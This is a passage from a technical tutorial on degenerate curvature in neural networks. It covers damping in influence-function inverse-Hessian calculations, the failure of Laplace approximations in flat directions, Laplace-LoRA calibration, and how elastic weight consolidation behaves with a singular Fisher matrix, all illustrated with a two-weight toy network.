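If h = −0.02, a damping of 0.01 changes it to −0.01, so the move still has the wrong sign and is now twice as long. If h = −0.0099, the undamped inverse magnifies the gradient about 100 times and the damped one 10,000 times. So γ has to be larger than the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue, as Wei and colleagues assume, and it should be larger by a comfortable margin.

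The damping needed to make every eigenvalue positive can be very large. Granziol's estimated spectrum for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on WikiText ran from about −82,000 to 21,000. Setting γ = 90,000 would make every eigenvalue positive, but the inverse would then divide by nearly the same number in the steepest upward-curving direction (111,000) as in flat ones (90,000). It would divide by only 8,000 in the direction of most negative curvature, so it would magnify that direction most.

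Substituting the Gauss-Newton matrix for the Hessian avoids this because it has no negative eigenvalues, so damping with any positive γ makes it invertible. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses a damped Gauss-Newton matrix on OLMo 2 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, and approximates it with EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC that re-estimates the eigenvalues from gradients.

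Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix also changes the answer. At (1.1, 1.1), the toy Hessian has an eigenvalue of −0.21 along (1,−1), while the Gauss-Newton matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. With γ = 0.3, the inverse of the damped Hessian magnifies that direction 11 times, and the inverse of the damped Gauss-Newton matrix magnifies it 3.3 times. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, an iterative solver's results were consistently further from those of further training with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the substitution may improve accuracy as well as stability.

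### Other ways to handle small eigenvalues

| Method | Positive curvature h | Zero curvature | Negative curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | 1/(h + γ) | 1/γ | Wrong sign if γ is too small |
| Pseudo-inverse | 1/h | 0 | 1/h, with the wrong sign |
| Cut-off at τ | 1/h above τ, 0 below | 0 | 0 |
| Damped Gauss-Newton | 1/(h + γ), with h taken from G | 1/γ | Does not arise |
| J gradient steps, no damping | (1 − (1 − αh)^J)/h | αJ | Grows exponentially with J |

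Damping magnifies an exactly flat direction more than any direction with positive curvature, whereas the pseudo-inverse ignores it. As γ shrinks to zero, the damped answer approaches the pseudo-inverse answer if g has no component in the null space, and otherwise grows without limit. The pseudo-inverse magnifies a direction with curvature 10⁻⁶ a million times but ignores one with zero curvature, so in a numerical calculation, rounding error may determine whether a flat direction is magnified or ignored.

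A cut-off moves that jump to a threshold τ, which someone has to choose. A gap in the spectrum would make the choice easy, but Meterez and colleagues found none in the tail. Heo and colleagues combine a cut-off with damping. They rank eigenvectors by h/(h + γ), keep the top ones, and then look for the best directions in the space they span.

How much a cut-off loses depends on how large the gradients' components are in the directions it discards. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove that, for the empirical Fisher, the mean square of the training gradients' components along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue h, so a typical component is about √h. When an influence formula multiplies two such gradients with the inverse Fisher between them, the direction contributes around √h · √h/h = 1 without damping, however flat it is, and around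 h/(h + γ) with damping γ. Each nearly flat direction therefore contributes little after damping, but there are a great many of them.

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these directions matter. They split the damped product into parts with different levels of curvature while an iterative solver was running, and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for good influence estimates.

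### Solvers that stop early

LiSSA, a common iterative solver for inverse-Hessian-vector products, starts from a vector v and repeats

r ← v + (I − α(G + γI)) r,

with G estimated on a small batch of data each time. If α is below 1/(h_max + γ), where h_max is the largest eigenvalue, r settles (apart from sampling noise) at (G + γI)⁻¹v/α. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations, each at least as expensive as a gradient.

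The steepest direction limits α, so flat directions converge slowly, and stopping after J iterations adds damping of roughly 1/(αJ) to the γ in the formula. This added damping can exceed γ. The default LiSSA settings that Wang, Deng and colleagues list are γ = 0.001, α = 1/5 and J = 1,000. With these settings, the magnification in an exactly flat direction would converge to 1,000, but after 1,000 iterations it has reached only 181, the converged value for γ = 0.0055.

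Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show how to choose LiSSA's settings from the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix. They found that LiSSA may not converge if the batches are too small. They also report that it can still work on large models if the damping γ is large enough, but a larger γ also means that LiSSA is solving a different, easier problem.

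Conjugate gradient, as Bae and colleagues describe it, finds the same product by minimising the damped quadratic. It uses the products it has already computed to pick each step, and in exact arithmetic it finishes in as many steps as there are distinct eigenvalues. Stopping early can leave out nearly all of the component in a flat direction. For the push (1,0) on the toy loss with γ = 0.01, the flat component is 0.70 after one step and reaches the correct 70.7 after the second. Conjugate gradient also tends to work poorly with curvature estimated on small batches, which is why Wang, Nguyen and colleagues prefer LiSSA's type of iteration.

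Their own method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each step so that flat directions converge faster, and needs hundreds of iterations instead of thousands. They evaluated it with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which involves retraining the model on many random subsets of the data and predicting each retrained model's output by adding up the influences of the examples in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings. For a convolutional network, averaging over several trained models, it reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone. So at least part of the apparent failure of influence functions comes from an inaccurate inverse.

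### Effective dimension

Adding up the fractions that damping keeps gives the effective dimension,

d_eff(γ) = Σ h_i/(h_i + γ).

This is the sum from the learning coefficient estimator, with γ in place of κ/(nβ). It is roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the answer. For the toy loss at (1,1), it is 0.995 when γ = 0.01 and 0.667 when γ = 1.

When the spectrum has no gap, the count depends heavily on γ. Suppose ten million eigenvalues fall as 1/i, from 1 to 10⁻⁷, which is close to the decay rate Meterez and colleagues measured in the tail of a Gauss-Newton matrix. Then d_eff is about 9,200 with γ = 0.001 and about 69,000 with γ = 0.0001. In the first case, the 1,000 eigenvalues at or above γ contribute only about 700 of the 9,200. The other 92% comes from directions with curvature below γ, so a cut-off at the same value would give a very different answer from damping.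 This may be why the low-curvature parts mattered so much in the work of Wang, Nguyen and colleagues.

Another common definition squares each term, which gives about 1,000 instead of 9,200 in the example above. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) use a quantity that reduces to this sum for linear models, and prove that it bounds how much predictions change, on average, when one training label is replaced. Their γ is also a weight-decay penalty in the training loss, and they assume that training ends at a minimum where the penalised Hessian is invertible. The bound therefore doesn't apply to damping added after training.

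### The answer depends on the coordinates

The toy network computes the same function at (1,1) and at (2,½). Suppose we again add the example with label 2 and weight ε. Its gradient is minus the gradient of ab, which is (b,a), and this vector is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue h = a² + b². The damped formula therefore predicts that ab will rise at the rate

(b,a)·(H + γI)⁻¹(b,a) = h/(h + γ).

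With γ = 1, this is 2/3 ≈ 0.667 at (1, 1), 4.25/5.25 ≈ 0.810 at (2, ½) and 0.990 at (10, 0.1). The pseudo-inverse gives 1 at all three points, so damping makes the answer depend on how the network divides its output between its two weights.

Damping can make the answer depend on the coordinates used for the weights, because it measures distance in those coordinates. If we write the weights as θ = Aφ for an invertible matrix A, the gradient becomes Aᵀg and the Hessian becomes AᵀHA. When H is invertible, A cancels out of g·H⁻¹g. For A to cancel out of the damped formula too, γI would have to become γAᵀA, but the software adds γI in any coordinates.

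With γ = 0.01 the first two predictions are nearly the same, at 0.995 and 0.998. The dependence is serious only when γ is comparable to the curvature or larger, but in a large network this is true for much of the spectrum. It matters less for comparing examples whose gradients point the same way, because damping then shrinks all their influences by the same factor. When the gradients point in different directions, rescaling the weights can change which example appears more influential. Bae and colleagues' proximal Bregman response, a retraining problem that the damped Gauss-Newton formula approximates, includes the same penalty on distance in the weights.

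### Choosing γ

Default damping values for influence-type tools typically range from zero to 0.01. In the table, TRAK and LoGra first project the gradients onto fewer dimensions.

| Tool | Default γ | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, conjugate gradient | 10⁻² | Wang, Deng and colleagues |
| Influence function, LiSSA | 10⁻³ | Wang, Deng and colleagues |
| LoGra | 10⁻³ | Wang, Deng and colleagues |
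| Influence function, explicit inverse for the last layer | 10⁻⁵ | Wang, Deng and colleagues |
| TRAK | 0 | Wang, Deng and colleagues |

For image-generating diffusion models, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, used default damping values of 10⁻⁸ for K-FAC and 10⁻⁹ for TRAK. They warn that damping values can be misleading to compare across software, because some programs add γ to the curvature of the average loss and others to that of the summed loss, which is N times larger for N training examples. TRAK's own code uses the summed loss, so for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a damping of 1 in that code equals 0.00002 on the average loss.

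Setting γ relative to the matrix avoids the trap. For pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, *MOONSHOT* (2026) follows earlier tools in setting γ to 1% of the mean of the Hessian's diagonal, which is also 1% of the mean eigenvalue. It describes the trade-off as one between numerical instability when γ is too small and worse pruning when it is too large. How strong a damping of 1% is still depends on the spectrum. For the ten million eigenvalues above, the rule gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the smallest eigenvalue and would change very little. (Pruning tools work with much smaller matrices, often one layer at a time.)

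Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues found that TRAK often failed completely when γ was too small, while K-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value. The rank of the matrices probably explains much of this. Their version of TRAK uses the empirical Fisher, and on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 images of cars and horses, they projected the gradients onto 32,768 dimensions. The matrix therefore has rank at most 5,000. If the training gradients are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse gives every training image an influence on itself and zero influence on every other training image, however similar the two are. With damping, similar images influence each other again, so γ changes the answer as well as stabilising the calculation. K-FAC's product structure doesn't limit the rank in the same way.

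Most users can't tune γ against the true answer, because that requires retraining. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues trained 500 extra models for each of their CIFAR benchmarks. It takes less computation to calculate influence with several damping values, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does over the course of training for a toy network with a singular Hessian.

### How sensitive are the results?

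Wang, Deng and colleagues ran the first large study of this question in 2025. They varied one or two settings at a time in influence functions, TRAK, LoGra and TracIn (which sums gradient dot products over training), and kept the other settings at their defaults. They used a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-2, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. They computed each LDS from 50 retrained models.

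Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting, and the best values differed between datasets and models. For influence functions with conjugate gradient, raising the damping term γ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The solver ran for only ten iterations by default and converges faster when γ is larger, so some of the effect may come from better convergence.

The best damping strength γ also depends on the number of projection dimensions. TRAK's developers were puzzled that its scores fell when they projected onto more dimensions, which should preserve more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that TRAK did poorly with 8,192 dimensions when γ was low, but that more dimensions improved its scores once they tuned γ. The extra dimensions bring the matrix closer to singular, so the old γ no longer suited it.

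They then looked for a way to choose γ without retraining. Their theory, for the empirical Fisher, says that LDS rises with γ at first, under technical assumptions that they admit do not always strictly hold. In their experiments it typically rose to a single peak and then fell. To locate the peak, they take the gradient q of a test output and compute

t_k = Σ q_i² h_i/(h_i + γ)^k for k = 1, 2, 3, and ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃).

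The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how equal the damped eigenvalues are in the directions that matter for q. If γ is far larger than all the undamped eigenvalues, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity and ξ is close to 1. If γ is tiny and the undamped eigenvalues are widely spread, ξ is low. The rule is to pick the γ at which ξ, averaged over some test examples, is closest to 0.5.

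They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression to a transformer trained on piano music. The chosen γ generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. They also tried setting γ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, from 10% to 90%, but none worked consistently. The rule looks like a clear improvement on a fixed default, but the 0.5 is empirical. The theorem compares ξ with a second quantity that, unlike ξ, requires retraining, and they replaced that quantity with 0.5 because 0.5 worked in all six settings, as did 0.4 and 0.6.

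## Does a Laplace approximation give trustworthy uncertainty?

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over a network's weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its error bars can be reasonable on inputs that resemble the training data, provided the predictions come from a linearised network. The Gaussian is usually a poor description of which other weights fit the data, because the prior sets its width in flat directions. Damping has a clearer meaning here than in data attribution because it comes from a prior, but someone still has to choose that prior's width.

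### From posterior to Gaussian

Suppose our prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². After n observations, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

nL(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2σ²).

Training with weight decay looks for a minimum θ* of this function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The local quadratic approximation around θ* then gives a Gaussian, as it did without a prior. Its covariance is the inverse Hessian of the negative log posterior,

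Σ = (nH + I/σ²)⁻¹ = (1/n)(H + γI)⁻¹, with γ = 1/(nσ²).

Elastic weight consolidation uses the same Gaussian as a penalty when a network learns a new task.

In a steep direction the data still determine the width, but where h_i is zero the variance is σ², however much data there is. The prior's influence therefore never disappears in a flat direction, whereas Mattei (2019) notes in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* that its influence on a model's parameters normally disappears as observations accumulate.

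The derivation needs an isolated minimum to justify its quadratic approximation. In a steep direction, the posterior's width is of order n^(−1/2), so the cubic term of the loss, multiplied by n, contributes about n · n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2), which vanishes as n grows. In a flat direction, the width stays at σ, so the higher-order terms don't shrink, and multiplying them by n makes the approximation worse as n grows. The Gaussian also covers only one peak of the toy posterior, which has an identical second peak where both weights are negative.

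In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove that for a ReLU network with at least one non-zero hidden weight or bias, the Hessian of the expected loss is degenerate at every set of weights that reproduces the true distribution. They conclude that a Laplace approximation at such weights is never valid. Adding a prior makes the covariance computable, but the region of low loss is still curved, and a Gaussian can't match that shape.

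### Samples leave the valley

For the toy loss with n = 1000 and σ = 1, the Gaussian at (1,1) has a standard deviation of 0.022 along (1,1) and 1 along (1,−1). This calculation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix G in place of H, as most implementations do, and ignores the small shift that the prior causes in the minimum.

Moving one unit from (1,1) along (1,−1) gives the weights (1.71, 0.29), whose product is ½ and whose loss is 1/8. Multiplying this loss by n gives 125 nats (units of natural-log probability), so the data are about 10⁵⁴ times less likely at this point than at (1,1). Under the Gaussian, though, this point is an ordinary sample, one standard deviation from the centre.

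At a distance s along this line the loss is ns⁴/8, which passes 1 nat when s is about 0.3. Roughly three-quarters of samples from the Gaussian are farther out than that. The average loss over all the Gaussian samples is about 375 nats, compared with about half a nat for samples from the exact posterior. The network's output averaged over the Gaussian is ½, although the trained network outputs 1 and fits its label perfectly. This problem is known in the literature as underfitting.

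Using the exact Hessian at the penalised minimum would help a little. The prior leaves a small fitting error, which adds some curvature along the valley and halves the variance there. As a result, the average output rises to about 0.75.

More data do not necessarily make the posterior look Gaussian. In *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, Wei and Lau (2023) plotted the posterior of the two-weight network a·tanh(bx). It was still far from Gaussian with 5,000 observations, even when the true weights were not at a singularity.

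### The evidence, and how to choose the prior

The same Gaussian gives an estimate of the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood of the data averaged over the prior. Statisticians use it to compare models. Integrating the Gaussian gives

log Z ≈ −nL(θ*) + log p(θ*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det(nH + I/σ²),

where p is the prior density. If H is invertible, the determinant grows as n^d. Keeping only the terms that grow with n leaves

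log Z ≈ −nL(θ*) − (d/2) log n,

the basis of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, set this beside Watanabe's general result,

log Z ≈ −nL(θ₀) − [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n],

where θ₀ is the true set of weights, λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. The two penalties agree only if λ = d/2 and m = 1. For the toy loss with n = 1000, the BIC penalty is 6.9 nats and Watanabe's is 3.5. For the crossing valleys of a²b² with a million observations, they are 13.8 and 4.3. A real two-weight network has this second form: Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a·tanh(bx) when the true output is zero.

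Keeping the prior inside the determinant only partly fixes the formula. Each flat direction then contributes a constant, so the penalty grows as ½ rank(H) log n. This rate is correct for the toy valley, but at the crossing of a²b² the Hessian is zero and the penalty does not grow with n. By Muta and Imaizumi's bound, the rank is at most 2λ, so this penalty can grow too slowly but never too fast, the opposite of BIC's.

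Watanabe's formula needs a value for λ, and sampling may not supply a good one. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ at 0.53 to 0.56 for small two-layer networks with 21 weights, where BIC would use 10.5. Those estimates look too low. Their simplest target function has three active ReLU units, and the derivatives of the output with respect to three outgoing weights and the output bias are linearly independent. The Hessian therefore has rank at least 4, which makes λ at least 2. (The bound assumes an analytic loss, which ReLU networks lack, but a smooth version of the network gave nearly the same estimates.)

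Practitioners also use the evidence to set the prior's width. With θ* held fixed, the Laplace evidence is highest when

σ² = ‖θ*‖²/d_eff(γ),

where d_eff is the effective dimension from the discussion of damping. The number of directions that the data determine thus helps to set σ, and the formula then applies this σ to all the directions that the data say nothing about.

Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, found that this way of learning σ conflicts with training on small batches, early stopping and normalisation layers. Normalisation conflicts with it because it can make a network's function independent of the scale of the weights before it. Shrinking those weights then lowers the penalty ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) without changing the loss, so the posterior has no peak at non-zero weights for the Laplace approximation to expand around. The thesis develops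 fixes and applies them to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, without assuming that any weights are independent.

Even if the evidence were computed exactly, the network with the highest evidence would not necessarily predict best. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the evidence measures how probable the training data are under the prior, and a model can score badly on this measure but still predict well once trained. They show that the evidence can be negatively correlated with generalisation across architectures, and judge the Laplace approximation to it poorly suited to architecture search.

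### A comparison with sampling

Murfet and colleagues tested Laplace approximations on networks small enough to sample well with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each network mapped three inputs to three outputs. It had one or five hidden ReLU layers of five units, followed by two 3-by-3 weight matrices, with or without a ReLU between them. A random network of the same kind generated the data, with Gaussian noise. The researchers trained the networks on 30 datasets of each size, froze the early layers, and approximated the posterior over the last matrix (9 weights) or the last two (18 weights), with a standard Gaussian prior.

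They measured the generalisation error, the divergence between the true and predicted distributions, on 10,000 test points. The theory predicts that this error falls as a constant divided by n. The table gives the fitted constant, so lower is better.

| Early layers, last two matrices | Trained weights only | Sampling, two matrices | Sampling, last matrix | Laplace, last matrix | Laplace, two matrices |
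|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, no ReLU between | 10.7 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 2,155 | infinite |
| 5 layers, no ReLU between | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,039 | infinite |
| 1 layer, ReLU between | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1,121 | infinite |
| 5 layers, ReLU between | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1,416 | infinite |

Sampling beat the trained weights in every case. Murfet and colleagues expected the two-matrix Laplace approximation to fail because two matrices in a row have the same valley as the toy network. They attribute its failure to numerical instability caused by the degenerate Hessian.

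The result for the last matrix is harder to interpret. The researchers had expected the Laplace approximation to be sound there. The output is linear in the last matrix, so with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior the posterior is exactly Gaussian. A correctly computed Laplace approximation would then have the right covariance and should come close to the sampler's result. An error hundreds of times larger than the sampler's points to a problem in the calculation, perhaps in the scale of the Hessian or the treatment of the prior. The infinite values also suggest a problem of this kind, because near a minimum a prior with variance 1 keeps the variance in every direction at or below 1. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about a Laplace approximation with a working prior, though it is good evidence that sampling a singular posterior can help.

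### Predicting with a linearised network

Stronger evidence of underfitting comes from image classifiers. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) approximated the curvature of a convolutional network with K-FAC and compared several ways of predicting. "Sampled" means drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network with them. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column measures how well each method distinguishes the CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, where 0.5 is chance.

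| Prediction on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Sampled | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampled, extra damping | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

The sampled and linearised rows use the same kind of Gaussian posterior. They differ in the function that turns weights into predictions. The linearised version replaces the network with

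f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*),

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The output then has a Gaussian distribution with variance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ.

Making predictions with a linearised network can improve on the plain Laplace approximation, even though it seems to add a second approximation. Immer and colleagues explain that using the Gauss-Newton matrix already amounts to linearising the network, so the Gaussian is a posterior for the linearised model, and predictions should come from that model too. In one of their examples, a classifier with a slope and an offset, the Gaussian includes negative slopes that the true posterior rules out. The original network gives backwards predictions for those samples, while the linearised one extrapolates from the network's behaviour near the trained weights.

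Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, add a geometric reason. With squared error, moving the weights in a direction in the null space of G does not change the linearised outputs on the training inputs, so the prior's variance in that direction does not affect them. In the toy network, J at (1,1) is (1,1), which is perpendicular to the flat direction (1,−1). The linearised output has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.032, which agrees closely with the exact posterior. If this explanation is right, underfitting should ease when G has a higher rank for the same number of weights. Roy and colleagues found that underfitting eased when they raised the rank by adding training data.

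On other inputs, a flat direction can affect the predicted uncertainty. For example, suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on examples where x₂ is zero. The data never constrain w₂, so the variance at the input (0,1) is exactly the prior variance σ². Some uncertainty is sensible there, but the user's choice of σ determines the size of the error bar. Doubling σ doubles the error bar without changing the fit to the training data.

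Extra damping also restored the accuracy in Immer and colleagues' comparison. This damping, introduced by Ritter and colleagues, adds a multiple of the identity to each of the two K-FAC matrices separately. Their product then contains cross terms as well as the intended prior, and the cross terms narrow the Gaussian further. Immer and colleagues warn that such damping can seriously distort a posterior. Roy and colleagues note a similar problem with a narrower prior, which reduces underfitting but shrinks the predicted uncertainty almost to zero.

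### Making the answer independent of the weights chosen

The toy network computes the same function everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but the Gaussian depends on where training stops. A sample at distance s along the flat direction has output 1 − s²/(a² + b²). With σ = 1, the average sampled output is 0.5 at (1, 1), 0.76 at (2, ½) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). The linearised prediction is nearly the same at all three points.

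A change of coordinates relabels the weights without changing the weights themselves. *On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals* (2018) shows that a linear change of coordinates leaves a Laplace approximation to an integral unchanged, as long as the volume factor changes too. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the Laplace evidence is invariant if one transforms every part of its derivation consistently. Neither result applies to two different sets of weights that compute the same function.

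Roy and colleagues address that case with a random walk. At each step they recompute G at the current weights and move randomly in the directions where it has curvature, going further where the curvature is small. They leave out the null space, much as a pseudo-inverse would. In the toy network, each small step changes the output by the same typical amount wherever on the valley it starts. Recomputing G means the walk can follow curved geometry. One step corresponds to the linearised Laplace approximation.

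They tested the walk on a network with 44,000 weights for MNIST digits and one with 270,000 weights for CIFAR-10, using the same prior width for every method. On MNIST, accuracy was 15% with sampled Laplace, 93% with linearised Laplace and 99% with the walk. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 72%, 86% and 91% in the same order, after they narrowed the prior so that sampled Laplace would work at all. When networks trained on MNIST were shown pictures of clothing, the methods' scores for recognising them as unfamiliar were 0.50, 0.76 and 0.91, again in that order.

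These are clear gains on small networks, but each prediction needs a multi-step walk. The method also needs products with the full G, because diagonal and K-FAC approximations break the invariance it relies on. Roy and colleagues also point to a related method, Bergamin and colleagues' Riemannian Laplace approximation, which adapts the Gaussian to the curved geometry of the weight space and improved the fit on a range of tasks.

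### Adapters for language models

A full covariance for a 7-billion-weight model would have 7 billion rows. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) instead applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing each weight matrix W and adding a trainable product BA of two thin matrices. At rank 8, this left about 6 million trainable weights in Llama 2 7B. The paper's method, Laplace-LoRA, uses the Fisher matrix with K-FAC and predicts with the linearised network.

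The product BA is the toy network with matrices in place of numbers. If A and B have full rank, each rank-8 adapter has 64 exactly flat directions. However, Yang and colleagues treat A and B as separate layers, and K-FAC ignores curvature between layers. Ignoring the curvature between the toy network's two weights at (1,1) changes the rows of its curvature matrix from (1,1) and (1,1) to (1,0) and (0,1), which makes the matrix invertible even without a prior. This doubles the variance of the linearised output. It also gives the flat direction a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 1, although the data do not support such a narrow width.

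Laplace-LoRA still improved calibration. On the smallest dataset, a set of pronoun puzzles called Winogrande, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 31.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 2.1%, with accuracy unchanged at about 67%. Applying the method only to the output layer gave an ECE of 22.8%, and an ensemble of three fine-tuned models gave 24.7%. A diagonal approximation brought no consistent improvement. On exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health, which the model had not been fine-tuned on, Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE from 34–38% to 16–26%, so much of the overconfidence remained.

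Yang and colleagues also compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's output scores by one number tuned on held-out data. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on five of six datasets, but its negative log-likelihood was only 0.01 to 0.05 lower. Temperature scaling therefore gives most of the measured improvement without a posterior. One practical advantage of Laplace-LoRA is that it can set its prior from the model evidence and needs no held-out data.

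Recent work has kept the restriction to adapters. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes full Bayesian inference as intractable for large language models and lists Laplace-LoRA alongside ensembles and adapters that learn a distribution over their weights. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same combination of Fisher matrix and K-FAC for diffusion language models. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) samples output scores from the linearised Gaussian with its full covariance, which Yang and colleagues found to work best.

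Newer results for Laplace approximations are mixed. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) used a diagonal version on BERT, a small language model, and found only a modest improvement in calibration. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes Laplace-LoRA for the memory its K-FAC matrices need and for having to compute gradients for every prediction. The thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) presents its own distillation method, which calibrates small models better than a Laplace approximation used as a baseline.

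*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains a probabilistic adapter from the start, using about 1.2 times as much compute as ordinary LoRA. On models with 7 to 30 billion weights, it reduced ECE by up to 84% and negative log-likelihood by up to 76%. Models of this size can therefore be well calibrated without an inverse Hessian.

### What calibration says about the posterior

Good calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average over a particular test set. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the Gaussian resembles the posterior. In Immer and colleagues' results, sampled predictions were right only 22% of the time, yet their ECE was 0.095, close to the 0.084 of the linearised predictions. On CIFAR-10, Roy and colleagues found that sampled Laplace had the lowest ECE of their three methods but was also the least accurate.

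Log-likelihood on test data is a stricter measure of prediction, but it has a similar weakness as a measure of how well an approximation matches the posterior. Wei and Lau study variational inference, which picks the distribution closest to the posterior from a chosen family. One coefficient governs how far that distribution is from the posterior, and another governs how well it predicts. Either coefficient can be larger, so one family can be closer to the posterior than another and still predict worse.

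A more direct check is to draw weights from the Gaussian and measure their training loss. If the quadratic approximation were accurate, n times the loss would be ½ d_eff(γ) nats higher on average for the sampled weights than for the trained weights. For the toy network, the predicted increase is half a nat, but the actual increase is about 375 nats. The linearised error bars on the training input are still accurate, because the linearised prediction doesn't evaluate the network at the sampled weights.

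## Does elastic weight consolidation protect old skills?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) partly protects old skills. It can prevent much of the forgetting when each input comes with a label for its task, but it does almost nothing when the network has to tell old classes from new ones. The method multiplies by curvature without inverting it, so a singular Fisher matrix doesn't stop the calculation, though it does weaken the argument that the method should work.

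### From a posterior to a penalty

A network that learns task A and then trains only on task B usually loses much of its ability at A, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a penalty on changing the weights that matter most to A. They start from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent,

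log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed. Everything the network learned from A is in the second term, and EWC replaces it with the Gaussian of a Laplace approximation, centred on the weights θ* at the end of training on A. To save memory it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. With n_A and n_B examples in the two tasks, the loss to minimise is then

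L_B(θ) + ½ρ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where F_i is the average squared derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to weight i. (Papers usually write λ for ρ.) The derivation gives ρ = n_A/n_B, but practitioners tune it. It also leaves out the prior, which would add the same small amount to every F_i, as damping does.

Training with the EWC penalty requires only its gradient, ρF_i(θ_i − θ_i*), so a zero F_i causes no numerical trouble. An inverse is needed only to sample random weight changes of the kind EWC allows. To do this, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a Gaussian with covariance (F + γI)⁻¹, where γI is a damping term.

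In the Gaussian, however, a zero eigenvalue means infinite variance, so EWC lets the weights move any distance in that direction. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on some of this freedom. They argue that a network with more weights than it needs has many equally good solutions to A, and that one of them probably lies close to a solution to B. Flat directions are therefore why EWC could work at all, provided they stay flat over the distance the weights move.

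### A free move that destroys the old skill

In the toy network, the full and diagonal penalties differ. At (a, b) = (1, 1), both rows of the Fisher matrix are (1, 1), so with ρ = 1 the full penalty for a move (Δa, Δb) is ½(Δa + Δb)², while the diagonal penalty is ½(Δa² + Δb²).

| Move from (1,1) | Actual old loss | Full Fisher penalty | Diagonal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.01 |
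| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |

For a move (t, −t) the full penalty is zero at any distance, although the old loss grows as ½t⁴.

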